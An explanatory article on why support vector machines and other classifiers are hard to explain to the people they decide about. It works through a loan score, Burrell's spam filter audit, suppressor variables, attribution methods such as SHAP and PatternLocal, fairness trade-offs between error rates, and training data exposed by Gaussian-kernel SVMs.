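# Explainability limits of support vector machines and other learning methods, and their consequences for affected users

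## How classifiers reach decisions about people, and what counts as explaining one

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or predict whether a borrower will repay a loan or default. Engineers usually use a learning method to derive the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. The program then applies the rule to new cases. An affected person is anyone a classifier makes a decision about, whether or not they use the system.

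A large share of classifiers are built to inform decisions about people. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) audited 289 published applications of SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare outcome to the training data. In 137 of them (47%), the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient, a borrower or a student.

Some learned rules are hard to translate into reasons that a refused borrower could follow and check. A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot tell how or why it was made. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that took its modern form in the 1990s, is a good example for studying opacity because the arithmetic of its simplest version fits on one line, yet the same arithmetic cannot be explained in the ordinary way in its more flexible version.

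### From an application form to a refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns €3,000 a month, has made two late payments in the past two years and has spent one year in her current job. Each of these measured properties is a feature, an input to the classifier. To train it, the bank gathers the same features for its past borrowers and labels each of them +1 for a default or −1 for a loan repaid. The learning method then looks for numbers that tell the two kinds of borrower apart. In the simplest case it produces a linear score:

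f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the applicant's list of features and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot product w·x means that the program multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Say that training has produced a weight of −0.5 for each thousand euros of monthly income, +0.8 for each late payment and −0.2 for each year in the job, with b equal to 0.6. The applicant's score is

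(−0.5 × 3) + (0.8 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) + 0.6 = 0.5

A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the bank refuses everyone who scores above zero, it refuses her. The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, so the weights alone don't rank the features by importance. If the bank had recorded income in single euros, the income weight would be −0.0005 and every decision would stay the same.

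The bank's classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person it wrongly flags, here an applicant refused a loan she would have repaid. A false negative is a person it wrongly lets through, here a borrower who defaults. The bank learns about false negatives when those borrowers stop paying. It learns almost nothing about false positives, the errors that harm applicants, because its records can't show whether someone who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

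Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.6 the bank would have approved this applicant, along with some others who would default. Organisations differ in which error they most want to avoid. Astvansh (2025) built spam classifiers for a company whose customer service manager preferred to avoid false positives, and therefore compared them by false positive rate as well as overall performance.

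The choice is harder when the decision concerns someone's health. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* describes a linear SVM that used the clinical records of 357 young adults to predict who would be functionally impaired within two years. It missed about 36 of every 100 who became impaired and wrongly flagged about 28 of every 100 who did not. A second SVM, trained only on a rating of each person's general functioning at the start, missed about 25 and wrongly flagged about 34. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was nearly the same (69.2% against 70.2%). Which classifier is better depends on whether it is worse to overlook a young person who needs help or to alarm one who does not, and that cannot be determined from the training data.

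### The support vector machine

Past borrowers can be plotted as points on a chart, with income on one axis and late payments on the other. If a straight line can separate those who defaulted from those who repaid, usually many lines can, and they will classify new applicants near the border differently. An SVM picks the line with the widest empty strip on either side, called the margin. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface in more dimensions, but the principle is the same.

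Real borrowers rarely separate so cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to training data that no boundary can divide without error. Their "soft margin" lets some borrowers fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, at a price. In the usual notation, training means making

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

as small as possible, on condition that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every past borrower i, where yᵢ is the label +1 or −1. The score equals +1 on one edge of the strip and −1 on the other, and the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight list taken as a vector. Small weights therefore mean a wide margin. The quantity ξᵢ measures how far borrower i violates it: zero for someone on or beyond the correct edge, more than one for someone on the wrong side of the line altogether. C is the penalty per unit of violation. A large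 C buys fewer violations with a narrower strip, while a small C tolerates more of them for the sake of a wide one.

Engineers choose C by trying a range of values. The brain-imaging study *Cortical morphological alterations in vestibular migraine* searched from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰, a range of about a million to one. An applicant close to the border can end up on either side of it depending on which value they choose.

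The support vectors are the borrowers who lie on the edges of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side of it. These borderline and surprising cases alone determine the weights. Most borrowers repaid without difficulty or defaulted as expected, and a bank could delete their records, train again with the same C and get the same boundary.

A kernel replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between two examples, which lets the boundary curve. The score is then a weighted sum of the applicant's similarities to the support vectors, and it generally no longer has a single weight for each feature.

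SVMs have become less competitive where data are plentiful and features are hard to define by hand. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) traces how language research papers cite SVMs, and suggests that they became mainly a benchmark for newer methods between 2007 and 2014, as deep learning spread. SVMs have remained more competitive on tables of well-chosen measurements. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, call SVMs and related methods a workhorse still widely used in science and industry, and cite work in mechanical engineering, chemistry, finance and seismology.

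An SVM's output reaches patients through EpiSign, a blood test for rare genetic disorders. The test measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at many sites in the genome. An SVM compares the patient's pattern with reference patterns for known disorders, and the laboratory reports a score between 0 and 1 for each disorder. The score expresses how closely the patient resembles a reference group. Goel, Goh and Stuart (2026), in *Clinical Epigenomics in Rare Diseases*, warn clinicians that it is neither a probability nor a measure of severity.

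A classifier can only assign people to the classes it has, however high the score. *Episignature-based modelled first-tier diagnostic approach in the Dutch Caribbean* (van der Laan, Luijckx and colleagues, 2026) reports test results for 19 patients, six of which were positive. One was from a three-year-old boy whose pattern matched Cornelia de Lange syndrome. Sequencing found a harmful variant in a gene associated with a different condition, Verheij syndrome. The test had no reference pattern for that syndrome because too few patients were available to build one. The researchers acknowledge that the match may be a false positive.

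### Three sources of opacity

The boy's doctors could check the classifier against a gene sequence, but a refused borrower usually has no such check, and the obstacle to an explanation varies from case to case. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity, using a spam filter as one of its examples. Later papers still start from these three sources, including *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies them to medicine.

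Some decisions go unexplained because the institution keeps its reasons secret. A bank may know that each late payment lowered an applicant's score by 0.8 but decline to tell her, to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the formula. The remedy is to disclose the formula to the public or to an inspector with the power to demand access.

A decision can also be opaque because the person affected lacks technical skill. If the bank sends the applicant its formula but she doesn't know what a weighted sum is, she still won't understand the decision. Teaching, a plain-language account, or someone competent to read the formula for her would help. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) rightly concludes from Burrell that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system, so a program may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice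 to a particular user.

The remaining source is a mismatch between how these methods work and how people reason. Training adjusts hundreds or thousands of quantities at once to reduce a total error, and no step corresponds to a reason a person would give. An expert with full access to a kernel SVM can recompute any score exactly and still be unable to explain it in terms a borrower would recognise. Neither disclosure nor education helps much, so the options are a simpler model or a separate method that explains the complicated one.

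Writers disagree about which of these obstacles is hardest to overcome. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats secrecy as hard to solve, but says explanation facilities inside the system can address both lack of skill and the mismatch. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, regards secrecy as the tractable obstacle, because a court or legislature can force disclosure but cannot make an incomprehensible system comprehensible. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because ending secrecy requires no new science but does require someone with power over the system's owner and the will to use it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) accordingly classes opacity that stems from power structures as "shallow".

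A shallow problem can still take a long time to fix. The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 published descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. Yet when the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline for answering, and the group judged the information available to citizens inadequate.

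### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that its own formula or rules serve as the explanation. The three-feature loan score is an example. Late payments added 1.6 to the applicant's score, her income subtracted 1.5, her year in the job subtracted 0.2, and the constant added 0.6. Nothing else went into the decision. An interpretable model must also be small, because no reader could take in a linear score with ten thousand terms, even though it has the same structure.

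A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished model's decision that a separate method produces. Three kinds are common:

- A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the score.
- A simplified stand-in model is a small, readable model that engineers fit to the outputs of the complicated one, either overall or in the neighbourhood of a single case.
- A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision.

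One counterfactual for the loan applicant is that with one late payment instead of two, her score would have been −0.3 and the bank would have approved her. Another is that the bank would have approved her if her monthly income had been just above €4,000. Whoever writes the letter decides which of these she hears about.

An explanation from any post-hoc method may not closely match what the model actually does, a problem of fidelity that interpretable models avoid. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, estimates each feature's share by removing features from the input, alone and in combination, and recording how the output changes. Bley and colleagues note that, with methods of this type, evaluating the model more times makes the explanation more accurate but requires more computation. An attribution can therefore be clear and plausible but wrong about the model, and the person who receives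 it cannot tell.

The survey *Multi-Task Learning Based on Support Vector Machines and Twin Support Vector Machines* (2025) lists interpretability among the lasting strengths of SVMs, while Bley and colleagues developed a new explanation technique because kernel SVMs are hard to explain. Both views are defensible, since a linear SVM with few features can be read directly and one with a nonlinear kernel generally cannot.

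It makes sense to use a simple model when it performs as well as a complex one. In the mental health study above, the single-feature SVM performed about as well as the one trained on all the clinical measures. But Bley and colleagues point out that the constrained form of interpretable models limits the relationships they can capture, so a simple model may perform worse when the real pattern is nonlinear.

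### Explanations for developers, auditors and affected people

A developer who asks why the model refused an applicant is usually looking for faults in the model. She wants to know whether the classifier relies on something absurd, such as the branch where the form was filed, and she will look at attributions over thousands of cases. An approximate answer is good enough if it identifies the right feature to investigate, because she can check it against the model itself.

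An auditor has to establish whether the system meets a standard without relying on the bank's assurances. A clear explanation of one refusal is almost useless for this. The auditor needs access to the model, or at least its outputs, and records of what later happened to the people concerned, broken down by group.

The applicant has only her own case and cannot inspect the system. She may want recourse, meaning steps that would get her a different decision in future. The counterfactual about late payments offers some, if she waits until one of them passes out of the two-year window. Or she may believe that the refusal was a mistake, perhaps because one of the late payments was never hers. Then she needs contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. A perfectly faithful attribution does not provide this, because it can correctly show that two late payments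 raised her score by 1.6 even if the record of those payments is wrong.

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) proposes tailoring explanations to people's roles. Patients would get a high-level account in nontechnical language and the right to consult a human expert. This seems sensible for a patient deciding on treatment with a doctor. But a high-level account omits the particulars that someone disputing a refusal would have to contest, so she would depend on the human expert, who must be able to examine the basis for the score and change the outcome.

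### Explainable and unfair, fair and opaque

None of these explanations shows whether the bank treats different groups of applicants alike. One common test of group fairness compares error rates. Take two groups of 150 applicants each, and suppose that everyone's true outcome is known:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Refused although they would repay (false positives) | 10 | 20 |
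| Would default | 50 | 50 |
| Approved although they would default (false negatives) | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 30 | 30 |

The classifier is right about 80% of the people in each group, so a bank that reports only accuracy will see no problem. But the false positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The classifier also approves too many applicants in group A who are not creditworthy.

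Besides equal error rates, a bank could reasonably require that the same share of refused people would have defaulted in each group. In group A, 40 people are refused and 30 of them, or 75%, would have defaulted. A hypothetical group C has the same error rates, but 100 of its members would repay and 100 would default. The bank refuses 70 of them, and 60 of those, or 86%, would have defaulted. As long as groups default at different rates and the classifier makes mistakes of both kinds, the bank cannot equalise both the error rates and the share of refused people who would have defaulted, so it has to say which standard it has chosen.

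The three-weight loan formula could produce the table above. If people in group B pay late more often for reasons that have little to do with whether they repay loans, such as irregular paydays, the weight on late payments will push more of the group's creditworthy members over the threshold. Anyone can read the formula, but reading it doesn't change the scores. Conversely, a kernel SVM with thousands of support vectors might wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants in every group and wrongly approve the same share of defaulters, yet none of the applicants it refused could find out why.

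COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if given access, but trade-secret protection prevents this. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to receive a false high-risk flag. Publishing the formula would have made the tool explainable, but it would not have corrected any of those flags.

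Accountability is another separate matter. Rost defines it as requiring that somebody can observe what the responsible party did, demand a justification before a competent body, and see that body impose consequences. For COMPAS, he finds no structured forum in which either the developer or the jurisdiction has to answer for an error. Defendants can appeal their sentences through the ordinary courts, but they have no dedicated channel for contesting the data used for the score.

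## A spam filter built on a linear support vector machine

The spam filter that Jenna Burrell audited for her 2016 paper is small enough to read in full. It came from a teaching exercise and is a linear SVM, so it scores each email with the same kind of weighted sum that the bank uses in the loan example. It has one feature for each of the 1,899 words in a fixed dictionary, which equals 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. It files the email as spam if the score is above zero.

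### Readable weights and an unrecognisable reason

All the features run from 0 to 1, so a reader can compare the weights directly, unlike those in the bank's formula, which used mixed units. The largest weights are for "our" (0.500810) and "click" (0.464474). Together, these words move the score of an email containing both 0.965 towards spam.

Burrell tested the filter on a scam email of the kind in which a stranger offers the recipient a share of a fortune, and the filter classified it as spam. When she removed only the references to money and the word "please", the filter classified the email as genuine, though a human reader would still have recognized the scam. The filter also correctly classified a real email from a friend and research collaborator as genuine, even though its formal, deferential style resembled the scam's.

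The filter classified both original emails correctly, but for reasons neither sender would recognise. People identify this sort of scam by its genre, with its effusive greeting, improbable fortune and appeal to trust. The filter has no representation of genre. It ignores word order, so a scrambled copy of the email would get exactly the same score. It flagged the scam because the scores of many ordinary words added up to more than the threshold, and removing a few of those words brought the total below it.

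Suppose the filter had caught the collaborator's email and he had asked why. A complete and accurate answer would list the dictionary words in his message and their weights. He could check the addition but not judge whether "our" deserves 0.500810, because nobody chose that number for a reason. Training adjusted all 1,899 weights together to separate two sets of old emails, and with a different dictionary "our" would have had a different weight. He would also find nothing in the list to dispute, since he did write "our", even though writing it is no evidence of fraud. Burrell counts this mismatch between method and human reasoning among her sources of opacity, and it arises here in a model that meets most definitions of an interpretable one.

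The sender could at least use the list of words to get a message through, by removing "please" and trying again, but a scammer could do the same and has more practice.

### West African senders and wrongly filtered mail

Scams of this type are so closely associated with Nigeria that people commonly call them Nigerian scams. Burrell raised the risk that a filter trained on them might learn to treat the country's name as evidence of fraud, and so send genuine mail from Nigerians, or from West Africans more widely, to spam folders. The filter would harm senders who never chose it, and most would never find out, because they couldn't tell whether the recipient had ignored their email or never seen it.

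In the teaching filter, "Nigeria" has a weight of −0.001861. The negative sign means that the word counts towards genuine mail, but its effect is negligible. The weight for "our" is about 270 times as large in magnitude.

A filter that gives no weight to "Nigeria" could still wrongly flag more genuine emails from Lagos than from London. A weight measures what one word adds when the filter already counts all the others. If scams that mention Nigeria also mention dollars and say "please", the filter can recognize them by those words, and the place name may add nothing. The same words might also be more common in genuine business emails from Lagos, which would then be flagged more often. Testing this would require running a large set of genuine emails from both cities through the filter and comparing the shares it flagged. Burrell's audit did not do this. It showed a risk and found that one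 suspected mechanism was absent from one small filter, but it did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

A later study, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), counted the campaign emails that filters marked as spam during the 2020 US election. It grouped senders by politics, not by region, dialect or first language. Gmail marked 67.6% of the emails from right-wing campaigns as spam and 8.2% of those from left-wing campaigns, while Yahoo marked 14.2% more of the left's emails than of the right's. Gmail also filtered a larger fraction of campaign emails as more of them arrived.

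These figures show that two large commercial services treated the same two groups of senders in opposite ways, which no one could have found by reading the explanation for a single email. They are not false positive rates, because many recipients would call an unrequested campaign email spam, and they do not show why the filters differed. The researchers needed no access to the filters' weights, and the same study design would work for emails from Lagos and London.

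### A correct weight that misleads

The weight of "our" is accurate but uninformative. An accurate weight can also be misleading, as an example with two features shows.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on x₁, the financial strain visible in an applicant's account in the month she applies, and x₂, the part of that strain due to the season. The bank estimates x₂ from other customers in the same trade. Write y for what the bank wants to know, +1 if the applicant will default and −1 if she will repay, and d for the seasonal effect. Then

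x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

where d is −2, 0 or 2 and has nothing to do with y. All six combinations are equally common. Defaulters apply in good and bad seasons as often as everybody else, so x₂ on its own is worthless for predicting default: a bank that used only x₂ would be right half the time. A bank that used only x₁, with the best single cut-off, would be right about four applicants in six, because a bad season makes some sound borrowers look strained and a good one hides some risky ones.

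With both features, the bank can be right every time by subtracting the season from the strain, because x₁ − x₂ = y. The SVM does the same, with weights of (1, −1) and a constant of zero. Every applicant scores exactly +1 or −1, so all six kinds lie on the edges of the empty strip. The strip is 2/√2, or about 1.41, wide, which is the widest any straight line can leave.

So x₂ gets a weight as large as that of x₁, although it contains no information about default and only cancels noise in x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If the bank recorded the seasonal effect in units twice as large, x₂ would be d/2, the weights would become (1, −2), and x₂ would appear to be the more important feature.

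An applicant with features (3, 2) scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the bank refuses her. A feature attribution that compares her with the average applicant, who has zero on both features, gives +3 for financial strain and −2 for the season. The arithmetic is correct, but she would naturally take it to mean that the season counted in her favour and that a higher seasonal figure would have helped her more.

If somebody changed only the recorded x₂, from 2 to 3.5, her score would drop to −0.5 and the bank would approve her, but she would still default. She also cannot make this change herself. If she waits for another season, d changes in both features at once. In a neutral month her features would be (1, 0), and her score would again be 1.

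A counterfactual explanation is no better. The nearest point on the boundary to (3, 2) is (2.5, 2.5), so the smallest change that would bring her to the threshold is half a unit less strain and half a unit more season. Half of that advice concerns a feature unrelated to default, and the person it describes cannot exist, because x₁ and x₂ always differ by exactly one in the bank example.

### Explanation methods that credit suppressors

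Stefan Haufe has worked on this problem with various co-authors since 2014. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age. But normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading, which makes age a suppressor. In photographs, lighting can also be a suppressor.

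*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the phenomenon in causal terms. The strain in the account has two independent causes, the applicant's true condition and the season. Once the bank knows how strained the account is, learning about one cause tells it something about the other. If the account looks strained in a good season, the season can't be the reason. Statisticians call this effect collider bias, and the paper treats it and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

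Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the popular explanation methods do in a more general version of the two-feature problem. The first feature contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second contains only noise, with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best possible linear classifier then has the weights

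w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂

where α is a positive scaling factor. The suppressor's weight vanishes only when c is zero. With c = 1 and equal standard deviations, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1, as at the bank.

SHAP, in its usual form, gives the suppressor x₂ a share of w₂x₂, which is zero only by chance. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, recovers weights proportional to w₁ and w₂. Counterfactual explanations always change the suppressor when the noise terms are correlated. All three methods describe the model correctly, because its formula does use x₂.

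The usual test of an explanation's fidelity doesn't catch the problem either. Researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the model gets worse. At the bank, removing x₂ reduces correct decisions from six out of six to four, so an explanation that ranks x₂ highly passes the test. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their general case.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical relationship with the outcome. They call this minimum requirement the "statistical association property" and maintain that people assume it whenever they use an attribution to check a model, look for causes or advise someone what to change. Even with a simple model such as a linear formula, a reader who takes the weights as a list of what matters for default will be wrong unless she also knows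 how the features depend on one another in the training data.

The requirement affects fairness audits. Suppose an auditor finds a large weight on sex in a hiring model. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to correct for a difference between men and women in another feature, such as a test score, that is unrelated to job performance. Haufe and colleagues point out that the auditor cannot tell which from the weight alone. In the second case, removing sex from the model would make its decisions less fair. The auditor needs to see outcomes by group, as in the comparison of error rates for the bank.

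It is uncertain how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of work, states that the extent is hard to estimate and probably varies a good deal between fields. Most of the demonstrations use artificial data, because only then can researchers know which features are truly unrelated to the outcome.

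### Pattern and PatternLocal

Haufe's "Pattern" method has offered a remedy for linear models since 2014. Instead of the weights, it uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. At the bank, the output equals y. The covariance with y is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the explanation becomes (1, 0) and assigns no importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues confirm that Pattern also gives the suppressor exactly zero in their general case. The few other methods that passed also use the training data and its correlations, not only the finished model.

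Brain researchers already apply the correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it to interpret models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions, because the raw weights would make connections that only cancel noise look related to behaviour.

The correction can miss relevant features because it examines them one at a time, and *cc-Shapley* notes that some information exists only in combinations. If applicants default when exactly one of two conditions holds, neither condition varies with default by itself, so measuring each one separately across all applicants would show both as irrelevant.

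Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to get round this by working locally. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with an ordinary explanation such as LIME's, which approximates the complicated model by a linear one near a single case. It then collects training examples and weights them by how close they are to that case. Among these neighbours it computes, for each feature j,

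aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where ỹ is the output of the local linear model and λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when neighbours are few. The numerator is Pattern's covariance again, restricted to the neighbourhood. A feature that the local model uses only to cancel noise should come out near zero.

They checked this on a three-feature problem in which the class depends on the product of two hidden signals. The first two features each contain one signal mixed with a disturbance d, and the third contains only d. On 2,500 random cases, LIME, SHAP and a gradient method all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none, as expected from the algebra.

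The next test used 40,000 artificial images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing simple shapes against a noisy background. The researchers knew which pixels formed the shapes, so they could measure how far each explanation differed from them. PatternLocal generally did better than the other attribution methods on the two nonlinear tasks. In one setting, where shapes appeared at random positions and angles against correlated noise, it did no better than an edge detector, which outlines sharp contrasts in an image without using the model.

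Brain scans with artificial lesions were harder. The researchers divided each scan into small regions and scored the explanations twice, once on all regions and once on only those with an importance above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Distance here means how far the importance would have to move to coincide with the lesions, so lower is better:

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Importance outside the lesions, top regions |
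|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. When all regions were counted, both it and the edge detector clearly beat PatternLocal. PatternLocal came first on distance only after the researchers discarded the weaker regions. They reasonably argue that this version is more realistic because people look at the highlights, but even then 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned lay outside the lesions. Integrated Gradients put less outside on average, though its results varied enormously from scan to scan. In the abstract, the researchers claim a consistent advantage for PatternLocal only on the artificial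 shapes, but in the conclusion they extend the claim to both benchmarks, which the results in the table don't support.

PatternLocal would also be hard to tune for real decisions. Gjølbye and colleagues chose its settings, and those of its main competitors, by comparing explanations with the known answer, which a bank would not have. The method also needs enough training examples close to each case, which means access to other customers' records, and it assumes that each feature represents the same thing in every example. The researchers expect it to struggle with user-generated content, where that assumption often fails. It looks more promising for loan tables than for photographs, but they did not test it on loan tables.

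Another approach is to remove the correlations before training, so that the model has no shared noise to cancel. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five such transformations with sixteen attribution methods on small artificial images. Three of the transformations brought average accuracy nearly back to the level of images with uncorrelated backgrounds, but some methods improved much less than others.

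### Describing the model or describing the world

Defenders of attribution methods reply that an attribution is meant to describe the formula, not to identify which inputs matter in the world, so if x₂ has a weight of −1, an accurate account has to include it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as the narrow task of splitting up one prediction and treats explanation as a broader category. It adds that a causal claim needs assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state them.

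*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) adds that SHAP has two versions, which treat missing features differently, and that neither is right for every purpose. One fills the gap with values from applicants in general, even if the resulting combination could never occur. The other uses only values that fit with what is already known about the applicant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial. It says that the first version credits only features that the model uses, while the second reflects the correlations in the data.

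The toy bank shows how much depends on the choice. Three kinds of applicant will default, and all of them score 1. Their explanations differ as follows, with the share of x₁ first and that of x₂ second:

| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | True to the model | True to the data |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3, −2 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| (−1, −2) | −1, 2 | ½, ½ |

The last applicant applied in a good season. According to the version that is true to the model, her finances counted in her favour and she was refused entirely because of the season. The version that is true to the data gives the season no share for the first applicant, because only a defaulter in a bad season can have a strain of 3, so x₁ alone identifies her as a defaulter. For the other two, neither feature is enough by itself, so the method splits the credit equally. A suppressor can therefore receive half the credit even from a method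 meant to respect the data. Wilming and colleagues found that this version also fails to exclude suppressors in their general case.

The reply is correct about the mathematics, and for some purposes an affected person needs to know about precisely the model. Suppose a sound borrower in a bad season has true features (1, 2), so her score should be −1 and the bank should approve her. If someone enters her seasonal figure as 0 by mistake, her features become (1, 0), her score becomes 1 and she is refused. Pattern would leave the season out of her explanation because the season has nothing to do with default. The SHAP version that is true to the model would give the season a share of zero because the recorded value happens to be average, even though that value is the error. The two weights alone would help her more, since they would at least show her that the seasonal entry affects her score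 and is worth checking.

But when banks send out attributions, they usually list them as reasons in a refusal letter, and the applicant will take each reason to be something about her finances that makes her a poor risk. Haufe and colleagues argue that advice drawn from such a list is relevant only to changing the model's output, and that applying it to the outcome itself would be irresponsible. This is true even of the informative feature, both in their example and at the bank. Strain in the account is a symptom of y, not a cause, so an applicant who tidied up her account before applying would lower her score without becoming any more likely to repay. Anyone who defends an attribution as a description of the model therefore can't also present it as advice on how to change the outcome.

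There is also evidence that attributions can provide surprisingly little information about the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In another, half of each did, so the watermark did not indicate the class. They also trained a further set of networks on photographs without any watermark.

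The first group of networks learned the shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on photographs like those they had trained on and only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. The networks trained on the even split scored about 0.89 in every condition. Because the two groups behave so differently, an attribution that describes the model should differ between them.

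Five attribution methods barely distinguished networks that had learned to rely on a watermark from networks that had seen it on cats and dogs alike. For every network examined, they gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the photograph accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while the difference between the two kinds of network accounted for 2% or 3%. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training.

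The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. Two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. These two methods seem to respond largely to the size of the numbers in the image, which depends on the convention used to store colours.

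An attribution that highlights a watermark may be faithful even if the network was trained without watermarks, because the network may still react to one. The study offers some support for this, since the networks trained on clean photographs dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set in which most dogs had watermarks. A network trained on the even split may also use watermark pixels to cancel the watermark's effect on the animal underneath, which would make the watermark a suppressor again. Neither possibility explains why a network that relies on the shortcut and one that doesn't should get nearly the same explanation.

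Clark and colleagues tested one network design with the methods' default settings, and only on photographs, so the percentages may not apply to emails or loan applications. Anyone who doubted an attribution for Burrell's filter could check it against the filter's list of word weights, such as the weight of "click". The watermark networks have no such list, and discovering that their explanations were unreliable required deliberately altered training data.

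## A diabetes classifier built on a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel

An SVM with a curved boundary lacks even the list of weights that Burrell's spam filter has, though the weight of "our" explains little. Researchers often study this case on the Pima diabetes data, which describe women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. Complete records exist for 532 of them, with seven features: number of pregnancies, blood glucose, blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, body mass index, age, and a "pedigree" figure that summarises family history of diabetes. About a third of the women had diabetes, and the classifier's task is to identify them.

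### A score made of similarities

The score of a kernel SVM is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where the sum runs over the support vectors. Each xᵢ is the stored record of a past patient, and yᵢ is her label, +1 for diabetes and −1 for none. Training gives her a number αᵢ between 0 and C, which determines how much her record counts. K measures how similar she is to the new patient x. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

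K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

Here ‖x − z‖² is the squared distance between two patients, the sum of their squared differences on all seven features. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. A large γ makes it fall quickly, so only close neighbours affect a patient's score (a narrow kernel), while a small γ lets distant patients affect it too (a wide kernel).

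In a linear SVM, K is the dot product, so the program can add up the stored records once, as w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and then discard them. The spam filter's 1,899 weights are such a sum. With a Gaussian kernel, the program has to keep the records, because each one has its own exponential curve around it. A higher glucose reading moves a new patient closer to some stored records and further from others, and the net effect depends on her other six measurements, so no single weight for glucose holds for every patient.

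The program must therefore keep the records of its support vectors, which can describe real people. Joanna Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traces the Pima data to patient records from a long-running epidemiological study of the Gila River Indian Community. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, statisticians now use the data for their quantitative complexity rather than their content. Anyone who receives a Gaussian SVM trained on these data also receives the seven measurements of every woman whose record is a support vector, even though Radin describes such data as "alienated from persons".

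This kind of leak is already a concern at secure facilities for confidential data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents software that simulates attacks on a trained model before its release, because attackers can sometimes infer aspects of the training data. The file for a Gaussian SVM contains training records, so an attacker who had it would hardly need to infer anything.

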